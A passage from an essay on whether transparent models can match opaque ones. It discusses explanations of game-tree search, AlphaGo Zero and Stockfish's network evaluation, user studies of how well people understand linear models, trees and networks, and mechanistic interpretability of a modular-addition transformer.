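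One example comes from Breakthrough, a game in which each player tries to get a piece to the far side of the board. The program chose a move with an estimated 87% chance of winning. Three other moves were clearly better on one extra statistic, which records how well a move does on average, whatever the position. But the chosen move ranked first on another, which records how well a move does as a reply to the move before it. A player can learn from this that the move is unremarkable in general but a strong answer to what the opponent has just done.

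Another enhancement tracks the best and worst results still possible after each move. Once the two are equal, the program has proved the outcome. In a second Breakthrough position, the program could report a guaranteed win in two turns, which a person can verify by following a few lines of play.

The explanations are less helpful when they rest on few simulations. In a position from Gomoku (five in a row), the program gave its chosen move a 54.9% chance of winning and reported that 95 of the 221 available moves had higher estimates, the best of them 100%. It had run only 4,671 simulations, so the moves estimated at 100% had presumably been visited very few times. The program explained that it had passed over the higher-rated moves because they scored slightly worse on another statistic. A user who doesn't know how MCTS treats small samples would probably conclude that the program had blundered.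 Kowalski and colleagues present their system, which builds its sentences from templates, as a proof of concept.

*Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model answers questions from the recorded search tree, without templates. Earlier systems translated each question into formal logic, which an expert had to adapt to every new task. Here, Llama 3.3 works out which position and moves a question is about, then writes an answer from the visit counts, averages and risks the tree stores for them. If somebody asks about a move that the search neglected, the planner can first run more simulations from that point. I think this is an advantage of search over a neural network alone, because the program can answer a "what if" question by computing what would happen.

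The system was tested with 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small puzzle in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The language model identified the right position for 20 questions but the right action for only 15. A rule-based check of whether the tree held enough evidence, which still involves a person, gave the correct result in all 21 cases. Fifteen of the final answers mentioned all the key facts.

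A language model's summary of a search tree can misstate the facts it includes. In Lu and colleagues' sample answer, the agent went left because that action had the best average value, −0.733 over 363 visits. The answer gives the risk of going down as 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. It also describes going left, with a risk of 58.4%, as relatively safe, which is false if the lower figure for going down is correct. It omits the fourth possible action. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the omission and call the results preliminary. The search tree records the decision exactly, but a user who reads only the language model's summary has to trust a second opaque model.

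The essay *Limits to Legibility* raises a deeper objection, using AlphaGo as an example. It calls the tree search naturally legible because the search's argument is a sequence of board positions. The neural network, which the essay considers the more important part, produces something like a feeling about a position, based on a huge number of games. One could modify the program to select a few continuations that agree with the network's evaluation. These might convince a human player, but the player would still have only a superficial idea of why the network evaluated the position that way.

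### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind (2017) announced in October of that year, makes it possible to test how much each part contributes. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how a single network changes two steps of MCTS. The network takes the stones on the board and the recent history of the game, and returns a probability P for every move and an estimate v of who will win. In the selection step, the program adds to each move's average a bonus proportional to

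P / (1 + n).

A move with a probability of 40% starts with a bonus 100 times as large as that of a move with 0.4%. It needs 99 visits before its bonus falls to that of the less likely move, if that move is still unvisited. The network thus keeps the search away from most moves. In the simulation step, the program uses v instead of playing the game to the end.

The network begins with random weights, and the program plays against itself, searching before every move. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

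(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c·‖θ‖².

The first term compares the estimate v with the actual winner z. The second compares the network's probability p for each move a with π, which is based on the move's share of the visits in the search, and the last keeps the weights θ small. The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own, so training the network to match the search improves it, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. The network therefore stores largely a summary of earlier searches, and the only outside knowledge is the rules.

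After three days and 4.9 million games, the program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated it on the Elo scale, on which a player who is d points ahead should score a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points corresponds to an expected score of about 76%. AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 with search. The same network without search, which played the move with the highest probability, reached 3,055. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula can't be checked for so large a gap, but the network alone would practically never win.

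The bare network is still a strong player. Its rating is only 89 points lower than that of AlphaGo Fan, which used search, ran on 176 graphics chips, and beat the European champion in 2015. Search with little learned knowledge does much worse. In their 2016 paper on the first AlphaGo, Silver and others rated Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs based on MCTS, at about 1,900.

These figures support the essay's view that the network matters more, but only roughly. Going from Crazy Stone to AlphaGo Zero adds almost 3,300 points, while adding search to the network adds 2,130. However, Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Zero also differ in age and hardware, and the network and search depend on each other too much to separate their contributions neatly. The network guides the search, and it would not have become good without search during training.

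Another experiment kept the search and the training games fixed and changed only the design of the network. Adding shortcut connections between layers raised the rating by over 600 points. Merging the separate networks for moves and estimates into one added about 600 more, partly because a single network runs faster. A program's strength can therefore vary greatly with the design of a network that nobody can read, even when its readable search stays the same.

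### A network in place of Stockfish's handwritten evaluation

Stockfish, a free, volunteer-developed chess program, allows a more direct comparison between a transparent and an opaque model. It uses alpha–beta search instead of MCTS. It looks ahead move by move, assumes that each side will choose its best reply, and skips branches that can't affect the result. For instance, once it finds a reply that refutes a move, it doesn't examine the other replies to that move. When it stops looking ahead, an evaluation function scores the position.

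Until 2020, developers wrote this function by hand. It combined terms for chess concepts such as material, mobility and king safety, using weights that the developers tuned by playing huge numbers of test games. Every term had a name and a purpose, although nobody could keep the whole function in mind.

In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network". Its inputs encode which pieces are on which squares. The first layer adds up one list of weights for each piece on the board. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program usually only has to subtract the list for a knight on g1 and add the one for a knight on f3. This makes the network fast enough to use at every position in the search.

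Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports matches between the two evaluation functions, both using the same search. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network scored 63% of the points, a lead of 93 Elo. In 40,000 longer games on eight processor threads, it led by 89 Elo. The margin of error was about two Elo, so chance can't explain the difference. The gap later grew as the networks improved. According to Stockfish's documentation page *Syzygy tablebases*, the handwritten function was about 250 Elo weaker, enough for the network to score about 81%.

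The developers deleted the handwritten function in the summer of 2023. By then the program used it only for lopsided positions, where its speed mattered more than its errors. It made up about a quarter of the code. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* estimates that deleting it weakened the program by about two Elo points.

Few comparisons on tabular data are as clean as this one, because the search, the hardware and the thinking time stayed the same. Experts had worked on the transparent model for years, and the developers called it "probably the best of its class". Its clear loss despite that work makes the necessity claim more likely to be true for this task.

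The test has two limitations. The program has to evaluate millions of positions per second, so a readable function that was more accurate but slower could still have lost. Also, people designed the terms of the handwritten function, and nobody fitted a GAM or searched for a short formula using the same millions of positions. The result is therefore better evidence about how experts' designs compare with a learned model than about the best transparent model that could be learned.

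Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) note in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that the network learned from the estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which still relied on human chess heuristics. Those estimates came from moderately deep searches that used a handwritten evaluation function, so a person could in principle trace how they were produced. The network compressed this knowledge into its weights. It then evaluated single positions better than the handwritten function did without search, because it had learned some of what a search would find a few moves later.

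Stockfish's developers have since brought human concepts back as inputs to the network. They had hoped to get ideas for inputs from the old code, but wrote in 2023 that this had not happened. Version 18 now gives the network information about which pieces are under threat, and version 19 adds features for pairs of pawns. The developers credit both changes with making the program stronger. A useful concept can therefore improve an opaque model too, much as well-chosen columns help any model of tabular data.

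### Chess without search

If a network can learn what a few moves of search would find, a large enough one might learn to play well without any search. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the estimates. To choose a move, the network scores every legal move once and picks the one with the highest score, without searching through possible replies.

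The largest network has 270 million weights. It can't play whole games from memory, because almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. It earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which the researchers call grandmaster level, but only 2299 in a tournament among programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points to this difference, argues that the evidence for such networks doesn't support "grandmaster", and prefers "master". The caution seems right to me, because an Elo rating depends on the opponents, and results in fast online games are weak evidence of how a player would do against grandmasters with time to think.

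The same tournament also included other programs with and without their search. In the table, "best move" means the program plays the move to which the network assigns the highest probability, and "best position" means it tries each legal move and plays the one that leads to the position with the network's most favourable estimate.

| Network | Best move | Best position | With 400 MCTS simulations |
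|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, also plays chess, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on the same principles. Search raised each network's rating by between 440 and 690 points. AlphaZero normally uses tree search and is much weaker without it, although *Limits to Legibility* states in a footnote that its network plays without tree search. But Leela's network without search came within 52 points of AlphaZero with search, so a better network can evidently replace a good deal of search.

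The large transformer has not fully replaced search. Stockfish, which supplied the training data using 50 milliseconds per legal move, had a rating of 2711. By the Elo formula, the transformer would score about 9% against it. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that perfect distillation is still out of reach. The opaque part of a program can therefore be the weaker one, since the network lost strength here by doing without search, the part that people can follow.

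The transformer also depends heavily on familiar positions. In Chess960, the back-row pieces start in one of 960 arrangements. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the transformer's strength drops towards amateur level in this variant. The network seems to have learned more about the positions that arise in ordinary games than about chess in general. A search that follows the rules works from any starting position, though its evaluation function may be less reliable in unfamiliar ones.

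Newer networks play better and need less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 191 million weights on games that Leela had played against itself with search. Running once per move, the network reached a rating of 2374 in a tournament where they fixed the rating of DeepMind's largest transformer at 2299, and it used less than one fiftieth of the computation of DeepMind's model. When the network scored every legal move, its rating rose to 2466.

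Search still improves play. *CHSM8* (2026) reports that another network, ChessLFM, gained about 310 Elo points from its own search, while the time per move rose from 24 to 759 milliseconds. The best programs still combine search and learned evaluation, but in quite different proportions. Leela uses a large network on comparatively few positions, while Stockfish uses a small network on more than 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware. Monroe and colleagues' network added over 100 points to Leela with search, and versions of Leela with such networks beat Stockfish in the final of a major cup. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites a rating list from April 2026 on which Stockfish led Leela by 3652 points to 3444.

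Stockfish's success counts against another claim in *Limits to Legibility*, that a program like AlphaGo would play worse if it spent more of its computing time on tree search and less on the network. That may be true of AlphaGo, but in chess the approach that relies more on search is at least as strong, although its network is small only relative to those of programs that rely less on search. Relying on search doesn't make Stockfish's decisions easy to follow either, since a person reading 500 million positions at one per second would need almost 16 years.

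A network that plays without explicit search may also look ahead internally. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found evidence of this in one of Leela's networks, which represented moves from later in the line it was about to play. If so, part of the search has moved into the weights, where people can no longer read it as a sequence of positions.

### Extracting chess and Go knowledge from the networks

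Some of what these networks have learned matches human knowledge. Silver and colleagues saw well-known corner sequences appear in AlphaGo Zero's games during training, although no human had shown it any. The program later preferred variations that professionals had not known. It learned ladders, a way of capturing stones that can run across the whole board, late in training, although human beginners learn them early. The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day of training. These observations about moves do not show how the network represents a corner sequence or a ladder.

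In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, published a study of AlphaZero's network. They picked concepts that people use, many of them from Stockfish's handwritten evaluation function, and computed each one's value in many positions. Then they tested whether a linear model, called a probe, could predict these values from the network's internal numbers. For many concepts it could, and the predictions improved as AlphaZero's training went on. So AlphaZero, which had learned only from the rules and its own games, had come to encode information about concepts that chess players already used. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it to choose a move. Probing also finds only the concepts that researchers think to test.

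In a study first published in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind used AlphaZero's search tree to look for concepts that people don't yet have. In a given position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with ones it had rejected, and searched for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that separated the two. They kept a pattern only if it helped teach another network to choose AlphaZero's moves in similar positions and was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

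Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn these concepts. Each first solved chess puzzles that illustrated them, then studied AlphaZero's moves for such puzzles, and finally solved new ones. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first. The grandmasters got no names or verbal explanations for the concepts and had to work them out from the examples.

With only four players, some of the improvement could be due to luck or practice with an unusual type of puzzle. Still, the result is evidence that human experts can learn at least some of what a superhuman network has learned beyond their own knowledge. But this is far from a transparent replacement for the network, which would require writing the extracted concepts into a readable evaluation function and showing that it plays as well. Neither study attempted this. Frosst and Hinton found that even for the much simpler game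 of Connect4, distilling a network into a tree recovered only part of what the network had learned.

A network's design can make such concepts easier to find. Monroe and colleagues' transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a separate token, so an analyst can see which squares a pattern of activity belongs to. The researchers trained a second network to split the internal values of one such transformer into 8,192 features. Many correspond to tactics such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and are most active on the squares involved. Some made no sense until the researchers looked at individual squares. The features in each layer are in arbitrary order, so the researchers labelled the first 20 from each to avoid showing only the best examples.

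The same basic design made Leela stronger, and Monroe and colleagues conclude that performance and compatibility with people need not be opposing goals. But they extracted the readable features from MAIA-3, a version trained to predict human players' moves and correct 57.1% of the time. One would expect a network that imitates people to contain human concepts. Finding equally readable features in the version that beats every human would be more surprising and more relevant to the trade-off.

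## Tests of whether people understand the models

The four grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero although nobody could read its network. Conversely, people can see every number in a model and still not understand it. Those who rank models by transparency assume that this is rare with linear models and decision trees. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people a model and checking what they can do with it.

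### Working out a prediction by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 people online, all with at least a high school education. Each of them worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with a handful of hidden units. Each model produced a yes-or-no output from two to five invented inputs with names like "a" and "b", so participants couldn't rely on knowledge of a subject. For the tree, participants followed a diagram. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet with blanks for every multiplication and addition. The researchers then changed one input slightly and asked for the new output, this time without providing the blanks.

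The table shows the share of right answers among the 930 participants who said they had really tried and who passed a simple addition test.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The order matches the ranking. On the original input, people did much better with the tree than with logistic regression or the network, but the difference between the latter two is small enough to be due to chance. On the changed input, people who worked with the network did not do significantly better than guessing.

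The scores are also low. If everyone who couldn't work out the tree's answer guessed, its score of 77% means that only about 54% of participants worked it out. The same calculation gives 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the network. Most participants apparently couldn't work out the answer of a linear model with at most five inputs, even with every step laid out.

Some of the difficulty may come from the worksheet. In the last step, participants had to compute 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is zero or more, so participants could have skipped the calculation if they had been told this. The scores therefore depend on how the researchers presented each model as well as on the model itself.

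Slack and colleagues also counted the elementary operations each prediction requires. In one of their trees, a short path takes 17 operations and a long one 32. People made more mistakes on trees that required more operations. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a single network. The study included no trees or linear models of that size, so it doesn't show whether the failures were due to the size of the networks or the type of model.

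### Noticing a model's mistakes

Being able to calculate a model's prediction is mainly useful if it helps people decide when to rely on the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 laypeople, who estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear regression. In the main groups, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. The groups differed only in how the model was presented, with either two inputs or eight and with its coefficients either visible or hidden.

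In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw the prediction, and then estimated the real price. Those who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow their model's predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following the predictions would have helped, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the average participant in every group.

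The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was much too high. People who could see the coefficients had the information to work out why, yet their own estimates stayed closer to the bad prediction than those of people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, found the same result.

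Two further experiments suggest why. In one, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there was a model. Those who saw the coefficients then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the harm from visible coefficients essentially disappeared. The coefficients had probably distracted people from the apartment itself, which a better display can fix. The experiments therefore show that transparency doesn't automatically make errors easier to catch, at least for laypeople using a model for the first time, but not that it inevitably makes them harder to catch.

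Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight coefficients of a linear model were the worst at guessing its predictions, worse even than people who saw the same model as a black box. They noticed this only when they re-examined their data, but it held in both of their first two experiments. Any chart that ranks models by transparency would place an eight-input linear model near the transparent end.

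### Teachers, estate agents and a random forest

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared transparent models with a real black box. The study recruited people who knew the subject, 168 who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. The models predicted whether a Portuguese student would fail the final year of high school, or whether a house in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant worked with one transparent model, either a linear regression or a decision tree, and with the black box, a random forest. Everyone saw a list of the most important inputs overall. Some also saw SHAP values for the forest, which estimate how much each input raised or lowered a particular prediction.

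Participants had to predict the model's answer for a given student or house, then name the model's most important input. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the transparent models and the forest on either task, and participants rated the transparent models as more confusing. But with 160 answers per group in each field, the margin of error on the difference between two success rates near 50% is about 11 points, so a moderate advantage for either kind of model could have gone undetected.

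The first task also doesn't require anyone to understand the model. A teacher who knows what sort of student tends to fail can often guess what an accurate model will predict. Slack and colleagues prevented such guessing by using meaningless inputs. They also had people work through the network's arithmetic, whereas Bell's participants never saw the forest's arithmetic. These differences may explain much of the apparent contradiction between the two studies. Bell and colleagues write that people can understand what a black box does without understanding how it works.

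People did worst at naming the most important input with the tree, because many picked the input in the tree's first question, even though an input that appears in several later questions can matter more in total. They did best with the linear regression, whose weights they could compare, and with the forest when they had SHAP values. Bell and colleagues warn that some participants misread what they were asked and named the most important input for only the case in front of them.

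Bell and colleagues suggest that black boxes may often be both the most accurate and the most explainable models. Their data support this only weakly. In the housing task, 85% of the houses that boosted trees ranked in the top quarter were above the price limit, but no participant worked with boosted trees. The forest that participants saw scored 78% on this measure, the same as the decision tree.

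Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) compared five common algorithms on four data sets, covering low- and high-stakes decisions, and asked users how explainable they found each kind of model. Users saw a much less gradual trade-off between performance and explainability than the straight line that researchers often assume. The trade-off also varied with the situation, so the researchers advise against applying theoretical recommendations from one application to another. They put their conclusion in the title of a later article, *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022).

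Such ratings are evidence against a smooth ranking of models by how clear users find them, but users can be wrong about how clear a model is. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-input model than in the eight-input black box, but their estimates were no closer to its predictions than to the black box's.

People may understand a partial explanation of a model better than a complete description. In the user study *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants more often correctly understood plots of each input's importance, or of the boundary between the model's answers, than the model's architecture, which contained complete information about the model. Seeing the architecture first did not consistently help them with the later explanations.

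### When a linear model is hard to understand

People's trouble with eight coefficients fits Lipton's objection to calling linear models interpretable and neural networks uninterpretable. If a linear model has 10,000 inputs, many of them ratios and products of the original measurements, a person who takes ten seconds per multiplication would need almost 28 hours to check one prediction. A network with two inputs and three hidden units requires only nine multiplications, which would take a minute and a half. The network is therefore far easier to simulate, even though the linear model has a simpler form.

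The comparison matters for the trade-off because linear models often need such engineered inputs to match the accuracy of more complex models. Adding them moves the complexity from the model into its inputs. The result may count as a success for a transparent model in an accuracy test, even though few people could explain its inputs.

Even a short linear model can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight for vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and other signs of vulnerability. In the following invented data, older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch the flu.

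| | Flu among the vaccinated | Flu among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older people | 160 of 800 (20%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Younger people | 2 of 200 (1%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| Everyone | 162 of 1,000 (16.2%) | 98 of 1,000 (9.8%) |

A linear model that knows only who is vaccinated gives the risk in percent as

risk = 9.8 + 6.4 × vaccinated,

where "vaccinated" is 1 for yes and 0 for no. With age as a second input, it becomes

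risk = 6 − 5 × vaccinated + 19 × older.

Both formulas reproduce the averages in the table exactly, and anyone can read them. But vaccination appears to raise the risk by 6.4 points in the first and to lower it by 5 points in the second.

The weights can also be nearly arbitrary when two inputs carry almost the same information. If a table of flats lists both the seller's and a surveyor's figure for floor area, and the two nearly always agree, a model with weights of 3,000 for the seller's figure and 0 for the surveyor's will predict almost the same prices as one with weights of 10,000 and −7,000. In the second model, a larger surveyed area seems to make a flat cheaper. Small changes in the training data may determine which model the analyst gets.

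*ML interpretability* (Räz, 2024), a philosophical analysis of transparent models, accepts that these problems are real but says they arise in using a model to understand the world, not in understanding the model itself. A reader of the two flu formulas knows exactly what each will predict, but would be wrong to take the weight for vaccination as the effect of the vaccine. This is a good defence of linear models if transparency means only knowing what a function does. Doctors and judges usually want to know more, and for them a readable weight that changes sign can be worse than no weight at all.

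### Two kinds of readability

Räz also looks for what makes people call both linear models and decision trees interpretable, and finds that they share surprisingly little. In a linear model, the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so people can understand the whole model from its behaviour at one point.

A reader can't infer a tree's predictions for small flats from its predictions for large ones. They have to start at the top, see how the questions divide the cases into groups, and look up the prediction for each group. A tree is readable because these groups have short descriptions, but only if the tree is small.

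No simple mathematical property covers both linear models and small decision trees. Small trees are generally neither linear nor continuous, and their predictions may rise and then fall as an input grows. Only functions that give the same output for every input belong to both classes.

Räz's distinction fits the experiments well. In Slack and colleagues' study, people had to follow a single case and did best with the tree. When Bell and colleagues asked which input mattered most overall, people did well with the linear regression and worst with the tree. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the fit is only suggestive, but the distinction would explain why neither kind of model is more transparent for every purpose.

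MARS, a regression method from 1991, combines features of trees and linear models. Like a linear model, it adds up terms, but its terms are functions such as max(0, area − 70), which stay at zero until an input passes a threshold, and products of such functions. The thresholds divide the range of an input into pieces, as a tree does. To keep the model simple, the method penalises it for having more terms and more thresholds. According to Räz, no theory determines how heavily each should count. If the designers of a single method have to choose between two kinds of simplicity, there is little reason to expect a single scale on which all models can be ranked.

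### What makes a network opaque

Philosophers and computer scientists have blamed the opacity of neural networks on five properties. The networks are large and nonlinear, and they work with continuous values. Nobody assigns meanings to their hidden units, and the networks learn gradually from small batches of examples in random order. One can test whether one of these properties is enough to make a model opaque by adding it to a model that everybody considers transparent.

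The result depends on which question an expert wants to answer. One is why the finished model gives a certain output for a certain input. Size alone can make this impossible to answer, since nobody can keep track of a tree with a million nested conditions. Nonlinearity alone does not prevent understanding, since people cope with the many tax systems that charge nothing up to a threshold and a fixed rate above it. Continuous values don't prevent it either, as in a small tree that uses height and age. A hidden unit that combines several inputs need not be a problem, because people often use such combinations, for example when they talk about mass instead of volume times density.

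Another question is how the training data led to the model's parameters, and size matters less here. In naive Bayes, each parameter comes from counting cases, so an analyst can trace any parameter even if there are millions. But training a network with only two parameters may involve adjusting them millions of times in an order that nobody recorded, and a different order might have produced different values. Gradual training therefore makes a model's origin opaque unless the order is guaranteed not to matter, though it doesn't affect how readable the finished model is.

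This argument leads to the bold hypothesis that no small model is opaque in its predictions. Slack and colleagues' results seem to count against it, since people did little better than guess a very small network's prediction after an input changed. But the participants were laypeople, and the hypothesis is about experts. Adding properties one at a time could also miss their combined effect. Many meaningless units may be much harder to understand than the same number of named units, as the earlier comparison with an encyclopedia suggested.

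Facchini and Termine argue in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems* that opacity depends on who uses a model, what they know and what they want to find out, and so is not a property of the model itself. Some neuroscientists who study human vision find neural networks more transparent than systems of rules, because a network can show how something built like a brain might recognise objects. A biologist who wants to know how a mutation causes a disease may find a decision tree and a neural network equally opaque, since neither describes the mechanism. Facchini and Termine suspect that the usual ranking of models by transparency reflects the interests of computer scientists, who mostly want to check how a system works inside.

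They distinguish access opacity, where people can't find out how the system works, from link opacity, where the model provides too little information about the thing it represents. The formulas for flu risk have no access opacity, but they have a lot of link opacity for someone who wants to know whether the vaccine works. Printing more coefficients would not reduce it.

A ranking can still be meaningful if it specifies the user and the task, because researchers can then measure which model people understand better, as Slack and colleagues did. DARPA's chart doesn't specify a user or a task.

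### Experts and large models

In most of these experiments, people used a model briefly and had never seen it before. Bell's participants knew about schools or houses, but they finished the whole survey in nine or ten minutes on average. A loan officer who uses the same scorecard for years has time to learn where it goes wrong, as did the engineers in New York who found errors in Rudin's data. Experiments longer than an hour are hard to run with many people, so researchers usually have to choose between realistic work and large samples.

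For *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, Bobek and colleagues (2024) interviewed 39 people from three groups, who differed in how much they knew about data science, data visualisation and mushrooms. The participants answered questions about explanations of a model that separates edible mushrooms from inedible ones. Bobek and colleagues found shortcomings in common explanation methods and concluded that different groups need different information. Interviews can show what confuses an expert, but 39 are too few to measure small differences between kinds of model.

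Christian Janiesch, one of the researchers behind the user ratings, similarly argues in a TU Dortmund press release (2023) that explainability should depend on the perspective of the people who work with a system and not only on mathematical analysis. That is reasonable for a tool in a hospital ward, but less helpful for a safety inspector, who needs to know what the system will do even if its daily users are happy with it.

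The tasks also don't work for large models. A person who did one multiplication every ten seconds would need more than 300 years to do a billion, and large language models use more than that to produce a single word. A test like Slack's would only confirm that nobody can simulate such a model by hand. It wouldn't show how well specialists understand the model, because they use software to look for meaningful parts.

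In a more informative test, specialists would have such software and enough time, and would then predict behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Gao and colleagues' prediction about brackets in nested lists came close, but it concerned a single circuit, and they had no comparison group without access to the circuit.

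## Inspection of trained neural networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a neural network has learned by examining its weights and internal values. Success would show that the network was opaque partly because researchers lacked the tools to understand it. They have succeeded completely with a few very small networks but have so far explained only fragments of large language models.

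### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) reverse-engineers a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, sums start again from 0 on reaching 113, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has one layer, 512 neurons and just over 220,000 weights. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to add nearly all the others correctly.

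No single weight gives the method away. The researchers instead looked at how the numbers that the network stores for an input change as that input goes from 0 to 112. They used a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were strong, and the later parts of the network used just five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. This suggested the following algorithm:

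1. For each of the five frequencies k, the network turns the input a into the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It does the same for b.
2. It adds the two angles with the identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is exactly 1 for the right answer.
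4. It adds up the results for the five frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network needs several frequencies because one would barely separate the right answer from the rest. With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.998. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the closest wrong answer scores about 2.6.

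The weights match this description closely. The connections from the neurons to the answers consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of their size. A simple formula with only one frequency accounts for over 85% of the variation in each of 433 of the 512 neurons.

Nanda and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output greatly increased the loss, while removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When they blocked the ten patterns, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the loss of about 4.73 from giving all 113 answers the same probability. These tests show that the five frequencies are enough and that the network depends on them. Drori's circuits for a nonsense task, by contrast, had shown only that a small part of a network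 can be enough.

The researchers could also follow the algorithm as it formed. In the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the answers. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric algorithm gradually took shape, although accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Then weight decay, which constantly pushes the network towards small weights, removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply. The network became easier to interpret in terms of waves in the same phase as it became accurate on new pairs, the opposite of what one would expect if there were a trade-off.

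Addition is a favourable case, however. A one-line program can do it, so an accurate transparent model clearly existed, and the researchers could recognise the trigonometry in the network. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models contain more and larger circuits, which solve much harder tasks.

### When the wrong tool makes a network look opaque

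Multiplication modulo a prime number at first seemed to require a messier algorithm. When researchers applied the same Fourier transform to networks that had learned this task, they found all the frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this apparent disorder came from the method of analysis.

The waves appear only after the numbers are reordered. Modulo 7, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Multiplying 2 by 4 then amounts to adding their exponents, 2 and 4, and looking up the sixth power, which is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition. Once the researchers sorted the inputs by exponent, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clear groups.

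This discovery did not change the weights, so a failure to read a network is weak evidence that nobody can read it. But finding the right order took some number theory, and nobody knows the equivalent for a network that writes essays.

An explanation of one network may also not apply to the next. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how networks trained under different settings had learned different circuits for the same additions. Simple networks without attention used every available frequency, about half as many as there are numbers, while transformers used far fewer. The paper argues that these solutions are variants of one abstract algorithm. If so, researchers can reuse the general idea but still have to check the details in each network.

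### More features than neurons

In the addition network, most neurons work with a single frequency, but neurons in large networks rarely have such a clear role. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers who studied vision networks in the 2010s found neurons that detected wheels and cars, and could see that the car detector looked for wheels below the car. Anthropic later found some neurons like these in language models, but the vast majority responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

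The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. In an invented example, a network has only two numbers in which to record three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is about law, and whether it contains computer code. It can give each feature a direction:

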